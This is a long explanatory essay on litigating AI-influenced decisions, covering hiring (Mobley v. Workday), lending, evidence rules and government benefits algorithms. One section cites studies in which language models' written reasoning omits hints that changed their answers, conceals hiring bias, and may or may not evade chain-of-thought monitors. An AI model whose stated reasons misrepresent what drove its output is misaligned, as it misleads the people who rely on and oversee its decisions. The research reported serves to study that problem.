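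If some employers ignore the labels, the average effect on hiring will be smaller, but an expert can still measure it across all employers. Judge Lin cited a case in which Costco wanted the court to examine promotions region by region because some regions showed no discrimination. That court found the regional figures unpersuasive, partly because Costco's top management controlled its promotion practices. Judge Lin's reasoning is easiest to accept if the injury is having to compete with an unfair score, since whether the employer looked at the score matters much more when the injury is a lost job.

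The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". This means that Workday's AI assessed the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the result either reached the employer or was an automatic rejection.

Judge Lin thought that a "low" label could count as a denied recommendation, but left the parties to work out whether "fair" or "good" would. The answer could decide the case. Suppose 30 percent of older applicants and 45 percent of younger ones are labelled "strong", while 80 and 84 percent get at least "fair". Older applicants are then recommended at two-thirds of the younger group's rate if only "strong" counts as a recommendation, but at 95 percent of that group's rate if "good" and "fair" count too.

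The definition leaves out anyone screened only on criteria that the employer chose, even if Workday's software applied them. For those people, Workday would be like the employer's spreadsheet in Judge Lin's 2024 order. An expert therefore has to remove those rejections from the data, or the analysis will attribute the effects of the employers' own rules to Workday's model.

Workday argued that it had no uniform policy, since each employer decides whether to turn the AI on and a tool's effect would depend on the employer's existing workforce. Judge Lin answered that the definition already excludes applicants to employers that left the AI off. She thought common evidence could show whether a disparity comes from employers' preferences or Workday's algorithms. Workday also pointed out that some plaintiffs lacked the minimum qualifications for some jobs, left signs of their age off applications,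 or received interviews. She held that being qualified is not an element of a disparate impact claim. Employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through Workday's software in the relevant period, but she did not think the scale of the alleged discrimination was a reason to withhold notice from people.

She applied a lenient standard, close to the plausibility test for a complaint, and meeting it meant only that potential members would receive notice. She left Workday free to ask for decertification, which would break up the group, after discovery had produced more evidence. Workday could then try to prove that its AI doesn't operate in a unified way, or that the AI merely carries out employers' preferences. It could also raise defences that apply only to some members.

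### A hiring example

Suppose 1,000 people over 40 and 1,000 younger people apply for the same job. An AI tool decides who reaches the reviewers, and the reviewers hire a fifth of the people they see from each group.

| | Over 40 | Younger | Ratio of the rates | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the tool | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.67 | 6.9 |
| Hired, out of those passed | 60 of 300 (20%) | 90 of 450 (20%) | 1.00 | 0 |
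| Hired, out of all applicants | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 0.67 | 2.5 |

The four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, uses this ratio. Under it, the agencies would generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool's ratio of 0.67 is well below that threshold, but the agencies wrote the guideline for race, sex and ethnicity, so it is only an analogy in an age case.

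The last column tests whether chance could explain the gap. If age made no difference, both groups would have the combined pass rate of 37.5 percent, and the gap between them would typically vary by one standard error:

√(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0217

The actual gap of 0.15 is 6.9 times that. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court indicated that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a suspect explanation, and courts still use that range.

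An expert should report both the ratio of the pass rates and the gap between them in standard errors. If each group had only 20 applicants, and six passed in one and nine in the other, the ratio would be the same 0.67, but the gap would be about one standard error, which could easily be luck. With a million applicants in each group, pass rates of 44.8 and 45 percent would differ by 2.8 standard errors, but hardly anyone would call that difference substantial. In a case as large as Mobley's, almost any gap will be statistically significant, so its size deserves more attention.

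The first two rows show that the disparity arose at the tool. The final hires alone couldn't show this. If the tool had passed 400 people from each group and the reviewers had hired 15 percent of the older ones and 22.5 percent of the younger ones, the employer would still have hired 60 and 90. In that case, a claim about the tool should fail. Final hires can also hide a disparity. If the tool had passed 300 older and 450 younger applicants and the reviewers had hired 75 from each group, the totals would look fair, but under *Connecticut v. Teal* the older applicants could still challenge the tool.

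However, equal hiring rates at the second stage don't show that the reviewers were fair. If the tool held older applicants to a higher standard, the 300 it passed were probably stronger on average than the 450 younger ones. Fair reviewers would then have hired more than 20 percent of the older group.

Combining data from different jobs can create a gap that doesn't exist in any of them. Suppose the tool passes 20 percent of applicants for a senior post and 50 percent of applicants for a junior one. If two-thirds of the older applicants but only a sixth of the younger ones apply for the senior post, the totals again come to 300 and 450. The gap is still 6.9 standard errors, even though the tool passed both age groups at the same rate within each job. An expert working with thousands of postings should therefore compare applicants within each posting and then combine the results.

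### Isolating the effect of advice

Stage-by-stage data works well when the tool filters out applicants, because nobody hires an applicant it has removed. When the tool only gives advice, reviewers see every file, and a gap in the scores may not lead to a gap in the decisions. The expert then has to estimate how reviewers would have decided without the tool's output.

According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, observational studies typically compare results before and after a court adopts a tool. If something else changed at the same time, as when naviHealth took over UnitedHealth's reviews, a comparison group that never got the tool can help separate the tool's effect from that of the other change. Suppose refusals rose from 10 to 18 percent in offices that adopted the tool and from 10 to 14 percent in offices that didn't. The best estimate of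 the tool's effect is then four percentage points, not eight, provided that refusals would have risen equally in both groups without the tool.

In the Lokken case, the facilities where UnitedHealth swore it didn't use nH Predict might have been that comparison group. But Judge Elkins excluded their records from discovery because the families couldn't contradict the company.

Comparing users with non-users at one point in time is cheaper but less reliable. With full applicant data in the Mobley case, an expert could test whether the gap between older and younger applicants' interview rates was wider at employers that had enabled a challenged feature. A gap of five percentage points at those employers and two at others would suggest that the AI added three. But employers choose whether to enable the feature, and those that do may differ in other ways, such as receiving more applications than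 they can read. It would be better to compare postings at the same employer with the feature on and off.

If a system uses a cut-off score, an expert can compare applicants just below it with those just above it. With a cut-off of 70, applicants who score 69 and 70 are almost the same, but only the second passes. If recruiters interview 5 percent of people just below the cut-off and 35 percent of those just above it, the cut-off is almost certainly responsible. If there is no jump, the recruiters may be ignoring it. The expert should check whether staff moved favoured applicants above the cut-off, which would make the two groups less alike. The result applies only to people near the cut-off, and it doesn't show whether the scores themselves are fair, so a plaintiff alleging age discrimination would still need to compare scores across age groups.

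The most convincing experiment is to show reviewers the AI system's output in randomly chosen cases and hide it in the rest. Any systematic difference between the two sets of decisions must come from seeing the output. Plaintiffs can't run this experiment on past decisions, and few deployers have run it, but researchers have tried it with judges.

### The randomised trials in court

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge either released the arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. A formula recommended one or the other using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score based on age and criminal history. The researchers had a recommendation for every case but gave it to the judge only in randomly selected cases.

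The percentages below come from their counts of cases.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail where the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the formula recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway.

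The overall rate of cash bail is misleading in the opposite direction, because it understates the tool's influence. The judge set cash bail more often when the formula recommended it and apparently less often when it didn't, and these changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate barely changed. A study of a hiring or benefits tool should therefore separate the cases by what the tool recommended.

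The same figures show how a tool can influence a group of decisions without being the likely cause of any particular one. Where the formula recommended cash bail, the lower limit for the probability of necessity is (51.6 − 43.3) ÷ 51.6, or 0.16. If such a recommendation never made the judge more lenient, about one in six of the arrestees who got cash bail in those cases got it because of the recommendation. As a group, they could show that the recommendation probably had some effect, but none of them could prove but-for causation from these numbers alone.

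A discrimination claim also requires estimating the effect on each protected group. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the team's first analysis of the trial, used preliminary data and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It found some suggestive evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, but found no substantial effect on racial differences. An average effect close to zero is therefore a poor defence if the tool helps one group and hurts another.

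A randomised trial can give the wrong answer if the same person decides cases with and without the tool. A judge who has seen the score in some cases may remember which sorts of arrestee it rates as dangerous, and so be influenced by it in cases where it isn't shown. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges, built from the Dane County data, to examine how a trial's design can change the effect it measures. An employer might avoid this problem by assigning some recruiters to work without the tool for the whole trial, but it would need enough recruiters to average out their different habits.

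*Triage Score* (2026) describes a later trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where judges made their first bail decisions from paper files, without a live hearing, and recorded them in an online system. The researchers could see everything the judges had seen, which makes it much more plausible to treat cases with matching files as comparable, even in an analysis that doesn't rely on random assignment. A deployer whose reviewers work entirely on one platform might be able to provide similar data. But if recruiters also telephone applicants, the log won't include everything they knew.

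### Mixed underwriting at Wells Fargo

In August 2025, Judge James Donato refused to let a group of borrowers sue Wells Fargo together over an underwriting process that they alleged discriminated against non-White applicants for home loans. The process combined software with human judgment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Class Certification* (2025) describes software called the Risk Engine, which placed each application in a credit risk class. Its largest component had 14,000 rules and more than 1,300 data attributes. The bank also used a scorecard simple enough to calculate by hand, which it said contained no AI. Underwriters saw some of the results, and nobody disputed that they made the final decisions.

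The borrowers wanted to bring a class action under Rule 23 with at least 119,100 members. Their expert, Amanda Kurzendoerfer, used regression, a method that compares people who are alike in other measured respects. Minority applicants still had lower approval rates than White applicants after she controlled for key underwriting factors, and the difference was statistically significant. The bank's expert, Marsha Courchane, did not substantially disagree with that finding. She argued that it couldn't show why the bank had denied anyone, and that finding out would require reading at least a sample of the files.

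Judge Donato held that the borrowers had no classwide evidence connecting the software to the gap. Their housing claim required "robust causality", and they had proved only a disparity. He also relied on *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court rejected a class of female employees because local managers had discretion over pay and promotions. The Court required some "glue" holding the reasons for all those decisions together. Wells Fargo's underwriters also exercised discretion, and Judge Donato found nothing connecting the reasons for their decisions.

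A class action could still succeed after this ruling even when an underwriter is involved. Judge Donato accepted that complexity alone is no barrier, and he objected mainly to the missing evidence of causation. The borrowers had measured the gap in final approvals, which can't identify the source of the gap, as in the hiring example. They could instead have tested whether similar White and minority applicants received different risk classes, and then whether underwriters approved White and minority applicants in the same class at different rates. The data for these tests may have existed, since the bank's workflow program stored some of the Risk Engine's outputs along with the final decisions.

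The choice of class members made the problem worse. All three proposed damages classes consisted of people whom an automated system had approved but Wells Fargo had ultimately denied. The automated approval helped to show that they were creditworthy, but if it came from Wells Fargo's own scorecard, it is hard to blame the scorecard for the denial.

The borrowers also argued that the bank itself had identified three inputs to its scorecard that might act as proxies for race: serious credit problems, the average age of the applicant's accounts, and recent credit inquiries. Judge Donato replied that the borrowers, not the bank, had to prove causation. The scorecard fits on two or three pages, so an expert could presumably have recalculated the scores without each input and counted how many applicants moved into a better risk class. That would have provided evidence about the software for the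 whole class of borrowers, though the expert would still have had to show how underwriters responded to a better risk class. The judge left the named borrowers to pursue their claims individually.

### The pending motions in Mobley

The Mobley plaintiffs now face the same Rule 23 standard in the same federal district, though Judge Donato's ruling does not bind Judge Lin. They asked for class certification on 14 September 2026, according to a 2026 report by Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The proposed classes allege race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposes the request. Judge Lin is due to hear it on 9 March 2027, together with Workday's motion to decertify the age collective.

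Workday says the three features at issue have too little in common. Bot Mutiny identifies them as Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two companies built them and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them separately. It also argues that recruiters decide whom to reject, so the court could judge only job by job whether Workday acted as an employer's agent. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

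The objection about different features partly supports using smaller groups. The plaintiffs could propose a separate class for each feature, with its own pass rates. Fetch would need a different calculation in any case, because the people it might disadvantage include past applicants it never showed to a recruiter.

The lack of an opinion on causation looks more serious after the Wells Fargo ruling. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications, but these totals can't show whether the AI, an employer's own rule or a recruiter eliminated the rest.

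The plaintiffs' best answer on human discretion comes from *Dukes* itself, where the Supreme Court said that if an employer used a biased test, every applicant the test might have harmed would clearly share a common question. Judge Lin quoted this passage in 2025. A score that one model gives to every applicant looks much more like a test than like a Walmart manager's opinion, at least until a recruiter decides how to use it.

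The age collective faces an easier standard than the proposed classes, even at the decertification stage, as Judge Donato noted when distinguishing an age case against Google. It could therefore survive if the classes fail. But without age data, the plaintiffs' evidence may be weakest on this claim, unless they can use graduation dates instead. The court in the Google case had told the parties to work out how to do that.

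## Admitting logs, re-runs and explanations as evidence

A jury can consider technical evidence only if the judge admits it. In a dispute over an AI output, that evidence may be a log the system made at the time, a re-run an expert did for the lawsuit, or an explanation software computed afterwards. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge assesses each for authenticity, for hearsay and, if it conveys an expert opinion, for reliability.

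| Test | Log | Re-run | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication (Rules 901 and 902) | An employee's testimony or a certificate | The expert's testimony about the version, settings and inputs | The expert's testimony about the model and the method |
| Hearsay (Rules 801 to 803) | Usually no obstacle for automatic entries; staff notes may need an exception | Usually no obstacle for the system's output | Usually no obstacle for the software's output |
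| Expert reliability (Rule 702) | Only if a party offers the score as correct | Yes | Yes |

### Getting a log admitted

Rule 901 requires the party offering a log to produce only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. An employee who knows the system can usually supply that evidence. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person's written certification instead of a witness.

Courts sometimes reject certificates. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, examines 19 federal opinions on a rule that lets a party authenticate evidence by showing that the system behind it "produces an accurate result". A Mississippi court rejected certificates for data on a UPS truck's movements because they didn't address the accuracy of the process. A deployer's certificate should therefore explain how the system writes each entry and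 how the company knows the entries are right.

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true, and the rules count only a person's assertion as a statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a marker and coordinates that Google Earth automatically placed on a satellite image were not hearsay. By the same reasoning, an automatic log entry recording that a tool gave an applicant a score of 64 at 1:50 a.m. is not hearsay either.

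A recruiter's note is a person's statement. The business-records exception in Rule 803(6) admits such a note if someone with knowledge made it around the time of the events it describes, the company kept it in the course of regular business, and the company regularly made such notes. The opposing party can still have it excluded by showing that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

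Whether a party needs the business-records exception depends on whom the evidence is used against. An applicant suing her employer can generally use the recruiter's note without the exception, because Rule 801(d)(2) treats an employee's statement about her work as the employer's own. The employer needs the exception to use the same note in its defence. Mobley would probably need it too if he offered an employer's recruiting notes against Workday. A note the recruiter wrote after receiving a lawyer's letter is unlikely to qualify. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court excluded a train engineer's statement about a crash because such statements were mainly useful for litigation rather than for running a railway.

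### What happened when courts trusted Horizon

The British Post Office scandal shows why an admissible log still needs testing. Post Office branches used Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated it as proof that money was missing and demanded that the sub-postmaster who ran the branch repay it. The UK government acknowledged in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* that courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters.

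English courts presume that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025) dates the present rule to 2000. Under this rule, a sub-postmaster had to point to a fault, although Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records. In 2007, Lee Castleton lost a civil case in which the Post Office had sued him over a shortfall of about £25,000. He had no lawyer and couldn't prove that Horizon, the Post Office's computer system, was wrong. The costs of more than £300,000 bankrupted him.

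In December 2019, in a case brought by hundreds of sub-postmasters, the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu's own records of known errors were important evidence.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence on the presumption in criminal cases. According to DIGIT, the government attributes the Post Office injustices to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and says that changing the presumption can't stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, but the presumption makes withholding evidence more effective, because the court accepts the computer record if nobody can produce the fault reports. Probable Futures, an academic project, proposed putting the burden of proof on the prosecution and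 using three levels of scrutiny based on a technology's complexity, transparency and regulation. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports a minister's assurance that work is under way to resolve the issue.

United States federal courts do not apply an identical general presumption, but the low standard for authentication can have a similar effect if the opponent has no access to the system. Suppose a hiring platform marks an application "viewed" whenever a recruiter scrolls past it. The log would be genuine, but it would wrongly suggest that the recruiter had read it. A party who doubts an entry should ask for the developer's list of known faults, the software's change history and the names of everyone who could edit the log. Comparing the entry with a separate record, such as the email server's timestamps, can also expose an error.

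### Re-runs and expert reliability

The output of a re-run is not hearsay, because it is not a person's statement. It therefore doesn't need to qualify as a business record, which it can't do because an expert made it for the lawsuit. The main obstacle is Rule 702, which requires the party offering the expert to persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

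Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges consider factors such as whether anyone has tested a method and how often it errs. An expert who first reproduces the original score has tested the set-up, and repeated runs show how much the output varies by chance. If the expert used a newer version of the model, the judge will want evidence that both versions handle this kind of file the same way.

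The opponent will probably argue that any mismatch makes the evidence inadmissible, while the expert's side will say that the jury can decide how much it matters. Furman (2026) notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had treated Rule 702's requirements as questions of weight for the jury. A 2023 amendment clarified that the judge must first find that those requirements are met.

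A blind re-review raises a further hearsay problem, because each reviewer's conclusion is arguably an out-of-court statement by a person. Rule 703 lets an expert rely on inadmissible material if experts in the field reasonably would, and courts often accept survey answers on that basis, so the reviewers may not all have to testify.

### How SHAP divides a score among inputs

The best-known feature-importance method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a game's winnings among cooperating players.

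SHAP starts from a comparison applicant, or an average over many, and changes the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values, recording how much the score changes at each step. Because an input's effect can depend on which others have already changed, SHAP averages each input's effect over every possible order. These averages add up exactly to the difference between the real applicant's score and the comparison score.

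Suppose a lender declines everyone who scores below 620. The comparison applicant scores 660, and a borrower with high debt, a short credit history and a recent missed payment scores 575. High debt always lowers the score by 35 points. A short history by itself lowers it by 10 points, and a missed payment by itself has no effect because the model does not deduct points for one when the credit history is long. Together, the short history and the missed payment lower the score by 50 points.

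In half of the possible orders, the short history comes before the missed payment and lowers the score by 10 points. In the other half, it comes after and lowers the score by 50, so its average reduction is 30 points. The same calculation gives the missed payment an average of 20. A simpler method corrects one factor at a time and leaves the others unchanged.

| Factor | SHAP value (points lost) | Points regained by correcting only this factor | New score |
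|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 35 | 35 | 610 |
| Short history | 30 | 50 | 625 |
| Missed payment | 20 | 40 | 615 |

SHAP ranks high debt first, while the one-at-a-time method ranks it last and puts the short history first. Both calculations are correct. SHAP divides the whole 85-point gap among the factors, and the one-at-a-time method measures what would happen if only one factor changed. Only the one-at-a-time method addresses but-for causation, by showing that the borrower would be approved if her history were corrected but would stay below 620 if her debt were.

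*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that popular explanation methods often disagreed in practice about which inputs mattered most, and that the practitioners interviewed had no principled way to resolve the disagreements. Choosing a different comparison applicant can also change the SHAP ranking. A judge might reasonably let an expert use SHAP to describe how a model works, but not to testify that the top-ranked factor caused the refusal.

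Even a perfect explanation of the 575 score can't show that the score influenced a loan officer. The SHAP values would be the same whether she relied on the score, refused the loan because she couldn't verify the borrower's income, or never opened the screen. Proving that the score influenced her requires the evidence about reviewers already described, such as her notes, the file history or a blind re-review.

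### A language model's stated reasons

A tool built on a language model may write its own explanation for a score, such as "rejected: limited leadership experience". A lawyer should first find out whether the tool wrote the reasons before or after the score. A language model produces text in sequence, so reasons that come after the score can't have caused it. Reasons that come first may have affected it but still leave out something that mattered more.

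In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested for such omissions. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are now outdated, so the percentages may not apply to a current hiring tool.

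In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had language models screen job candidates, changing the candidates' apparent race and sex while keeping their qualifications the same. Once the instructions included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias.

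There is also evidence that written reasoning can be informative. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model struggles to hide what it is doing when a task is too hard to complete without writing out the steps. Judging a résumé is probably not that kind of task, because a model can score one without writing anything first.

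An expert can use the tool's stated reasons to choose which input to change in a re-run. If the stated reason was limited leadership experience, the expert can add two years as a team leader to the résumé and see whether the rejection rate falls.

An inaccurate reason from the tool can still be good evidence that the tool influenced the reviewer. Suppose the first page of the résumé says the applicant managed twelve people, but the recruiter's note repeats the tool's phrase "limited leadership experience". The recruiter probably got that idea from the tool, whatever produced the score. If the applicant offers the tool's text only to show what the recruiter read, she doesn't have to prove that it was true or that it described the model correctly.

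### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses. It doesn't clearly apply if a party submits an AI system's conclusion with only a certificate, or through a technician who ran the program but can't explain it. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. Under the proposal, a judge could admit "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert only if it met Rule 702's reliability requirements. The proposal covered only evidence that Rule 702 would have governed if it had come from a witness, and it exempted "simple scientific instruments".

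According to the draft minutes attached to Furman's report, three of the 59 written comments received by the deadline supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters objected to the rule's breadth. WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that "machine-generated" would literally include a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, also found the rule too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others feared that it would encourage parties to use AI evidence without an expert.

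Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. In hearing testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), a witness reported finding no case in which a party had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The Justice Department told the committee it would prefer no rule. A federal defender replied that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents from an AI tool's inferences about how the people mentioned in those contents are related.

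In May 2026, the committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general, require notice to the other side and drop the exemption for instruments. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as validation studies showing a low error rate, might be enough. Under the draft note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the output.

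The committee did not send the revised draft out for comment, planning to consult experts first. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, one purpose of the October symposium was to decide whether the rule is necessary. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the committee met in Boston on 15 October and began with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the AI rules project. As of December 2026, Rule 707 remains a proposal, and the Texas Law Review essay puts its earliest possible effective date at December 2029. Ontario is also drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, expected the text in November.

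The draft doesn't directly address whether Rule 707 would cover the system's output in the contested decision, but its wording suggests that this depends on what a party uses the output to prove. When the applicant offers her score of 64 to show what the recruiter saw, she isn't asking the jury to believe that she deserved it. Any employee who had seen the screen could testify to the number without being an expert, so the rule shouldn't apply. The Lokken families could likewise offer nH Predict's estimated discharge dates to show what information staff had.

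The rule would probably apply if the employer offered the score of 64 to prove that she was a weak candidate, because the score would then be an opinion about her suitability. It would also cover a SHAP chart that a party submitted, without an expert, to explain why the tool gave her that score.

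## Challenges to government benefits decisions

Someone who loses a disability budget or unemployment pay often doesn't have to prove that an AI system's output changed the decision. A government agency must generally give the person notice of what it is doing, reasons they can dispute, and a fair chance to dispute them. If it doesn't, a court can set the decision aside. The rules on logs, re-runs and expert witnesses matter most to plaintiffs who must prove that an output changed a decision.

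In the United States, much of the law on these challenges comes from the constitutional right to due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process an agency owes by weighing the person's interest, the risk that the existing procedure produces mistakes, and the burden of a better one. Courts assess that risk for the procedure as a whole, so evidence that a tool is often wrong helps a claimant even if she can't show that it was wrong about her.

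Courts also generally judge an agency on the reasons it gave at the time, a rule from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). If a benefits office refuses a claim and gives the reason as "risk score too high", its lawyers usually can't defend the refusal in court by arguing that the claimant also earned too much. A private employer, by contrast, might defeat an age discrimination claim with a second reason of that kind.

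### Disability budgets and care hours

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. An assessor visits each person, ticks boxes about their needs and enters the answers in a form, which the state's software converts into a yearly budget. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the figures for one plaintiff's budget. The software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made further adjustments.

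In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the software's total was the budget, so nobody had to prove that the software influenced it. The participants struggled to find out how the software had reached that total. Courthouse News reports that Idaho cut the benchmark budget from $54,965 to $24,476, and that the participants accused the state of keeping the formula secret. Judge B. Lynn Winmill blocked the reductions and then rejected two versions of the state's notice because they didn't explain why a budget had fallen. The state argued on appeal that calculating a lower budget didn't deprive anyone of property. But the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction for the whole class, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

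In March 2016, Winmill ruled on the tool itself. Idaho had started with 3,512 records for building it but could use only 733 (21 percent). Many of the others contained obvious errors, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The state replied that the remaining sample was still statistically adequate, but Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested there were others no one had found.

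A state programme manager estimated that about 15 percent of participants might need more than the tool gave them. Before the state stopped letting staff reconsider the tool's figures, staff raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. That percentage may overstate the tool's overall error rate, since people with the worst budgets probably had the most reason to object. ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* quotes Winmill's conclusion that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". Participants did not have to show what their own budgets would have been with sound data.

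In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to allocate hours of help with tasks such as bathing and dressing. Disabled residents sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour. *ARChoices*, a briefing by the residents' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, reports that the director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm.

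In the final ruling, in May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm because the public had not had adequate notice of the rules adopting it. The ruling did not depend on the algorithm's accuracy. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that a legislative body approved an emergency rule the same week.

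A but-for test would have been hard to apply in Arkansas because a court would have had to guess how many hours each person would have received under another tool that the state had not yet chosen. The number of hours a nurse would have awarded was not a suitable comparison, since the federal Medicaid agency had told the state it would not approve "professional discretion" as a method, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

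### Fraud findings, debts and scores nobody could check

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the records differed. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking. If a claimant missed the deadline or gave an answer that the system treated as unsatisfactory, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding with no human involvement. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times their value.

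A state review of about 22,000 of these automated findings found no fraud in 93 percent of them. A larger review found errors in 85 percent of about 40,000 findings that the software made alone, and in 44 percent of about 22,600 in which staff had taken some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure exactly what they contributed, but an error rate of 44 percent is still a poor result for a human check.

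In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the federal appeals court covering Michigan let claimants pursue due process claims against agency officials, alleging that the agency had taken their money without adequate notice or a chance to respond. Because such a claim concerns the procedure the agency followed before taking the money, even someone who had misreported her income could bring it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, needed only simple arithmetic. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, the scheme would attribute A$1,000 of income to her in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported none. Unless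 she could produce old payslips, she might receive a bill to repay benefits.

In November 2019, the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government lacked evidence that Amato owed the money, so the Federal Court did not have to work out what a careful official would have decided about her benefits.

Similar reasoning has helped public employees. Houston's school district used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The company treated its formula as a trade secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' procedural due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. Even a known error was hard to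 fix, since each score depended on other teachers' results and the district was unwilling to pay to recalculate them all.

The same judge dismissed the teachers' claim that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use rationally. The teachers could more easily show that they couldn't check a score than that the method behind it was irrational.

### When an official's name is on the decision

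Claimants have had less success when an official signs the decision and the software only helps. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a work permit challenged the government's use of Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that lets immigration officers view many applications together and draft refusal notes. The Federal Court held that a visa officer, not software, had made the decision. The judge accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, a description the government disputes, but considered this irrelevant. In his view, a court should ask whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable, whatever tools the officer used.

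Under this approach, an applicant whose refusal makes no sense can have it set aside without proving anything about Chinook. The approach helps applicants much less when the reasons look adequate but came from a template, or when the officer never read the documents cited in the reasons.

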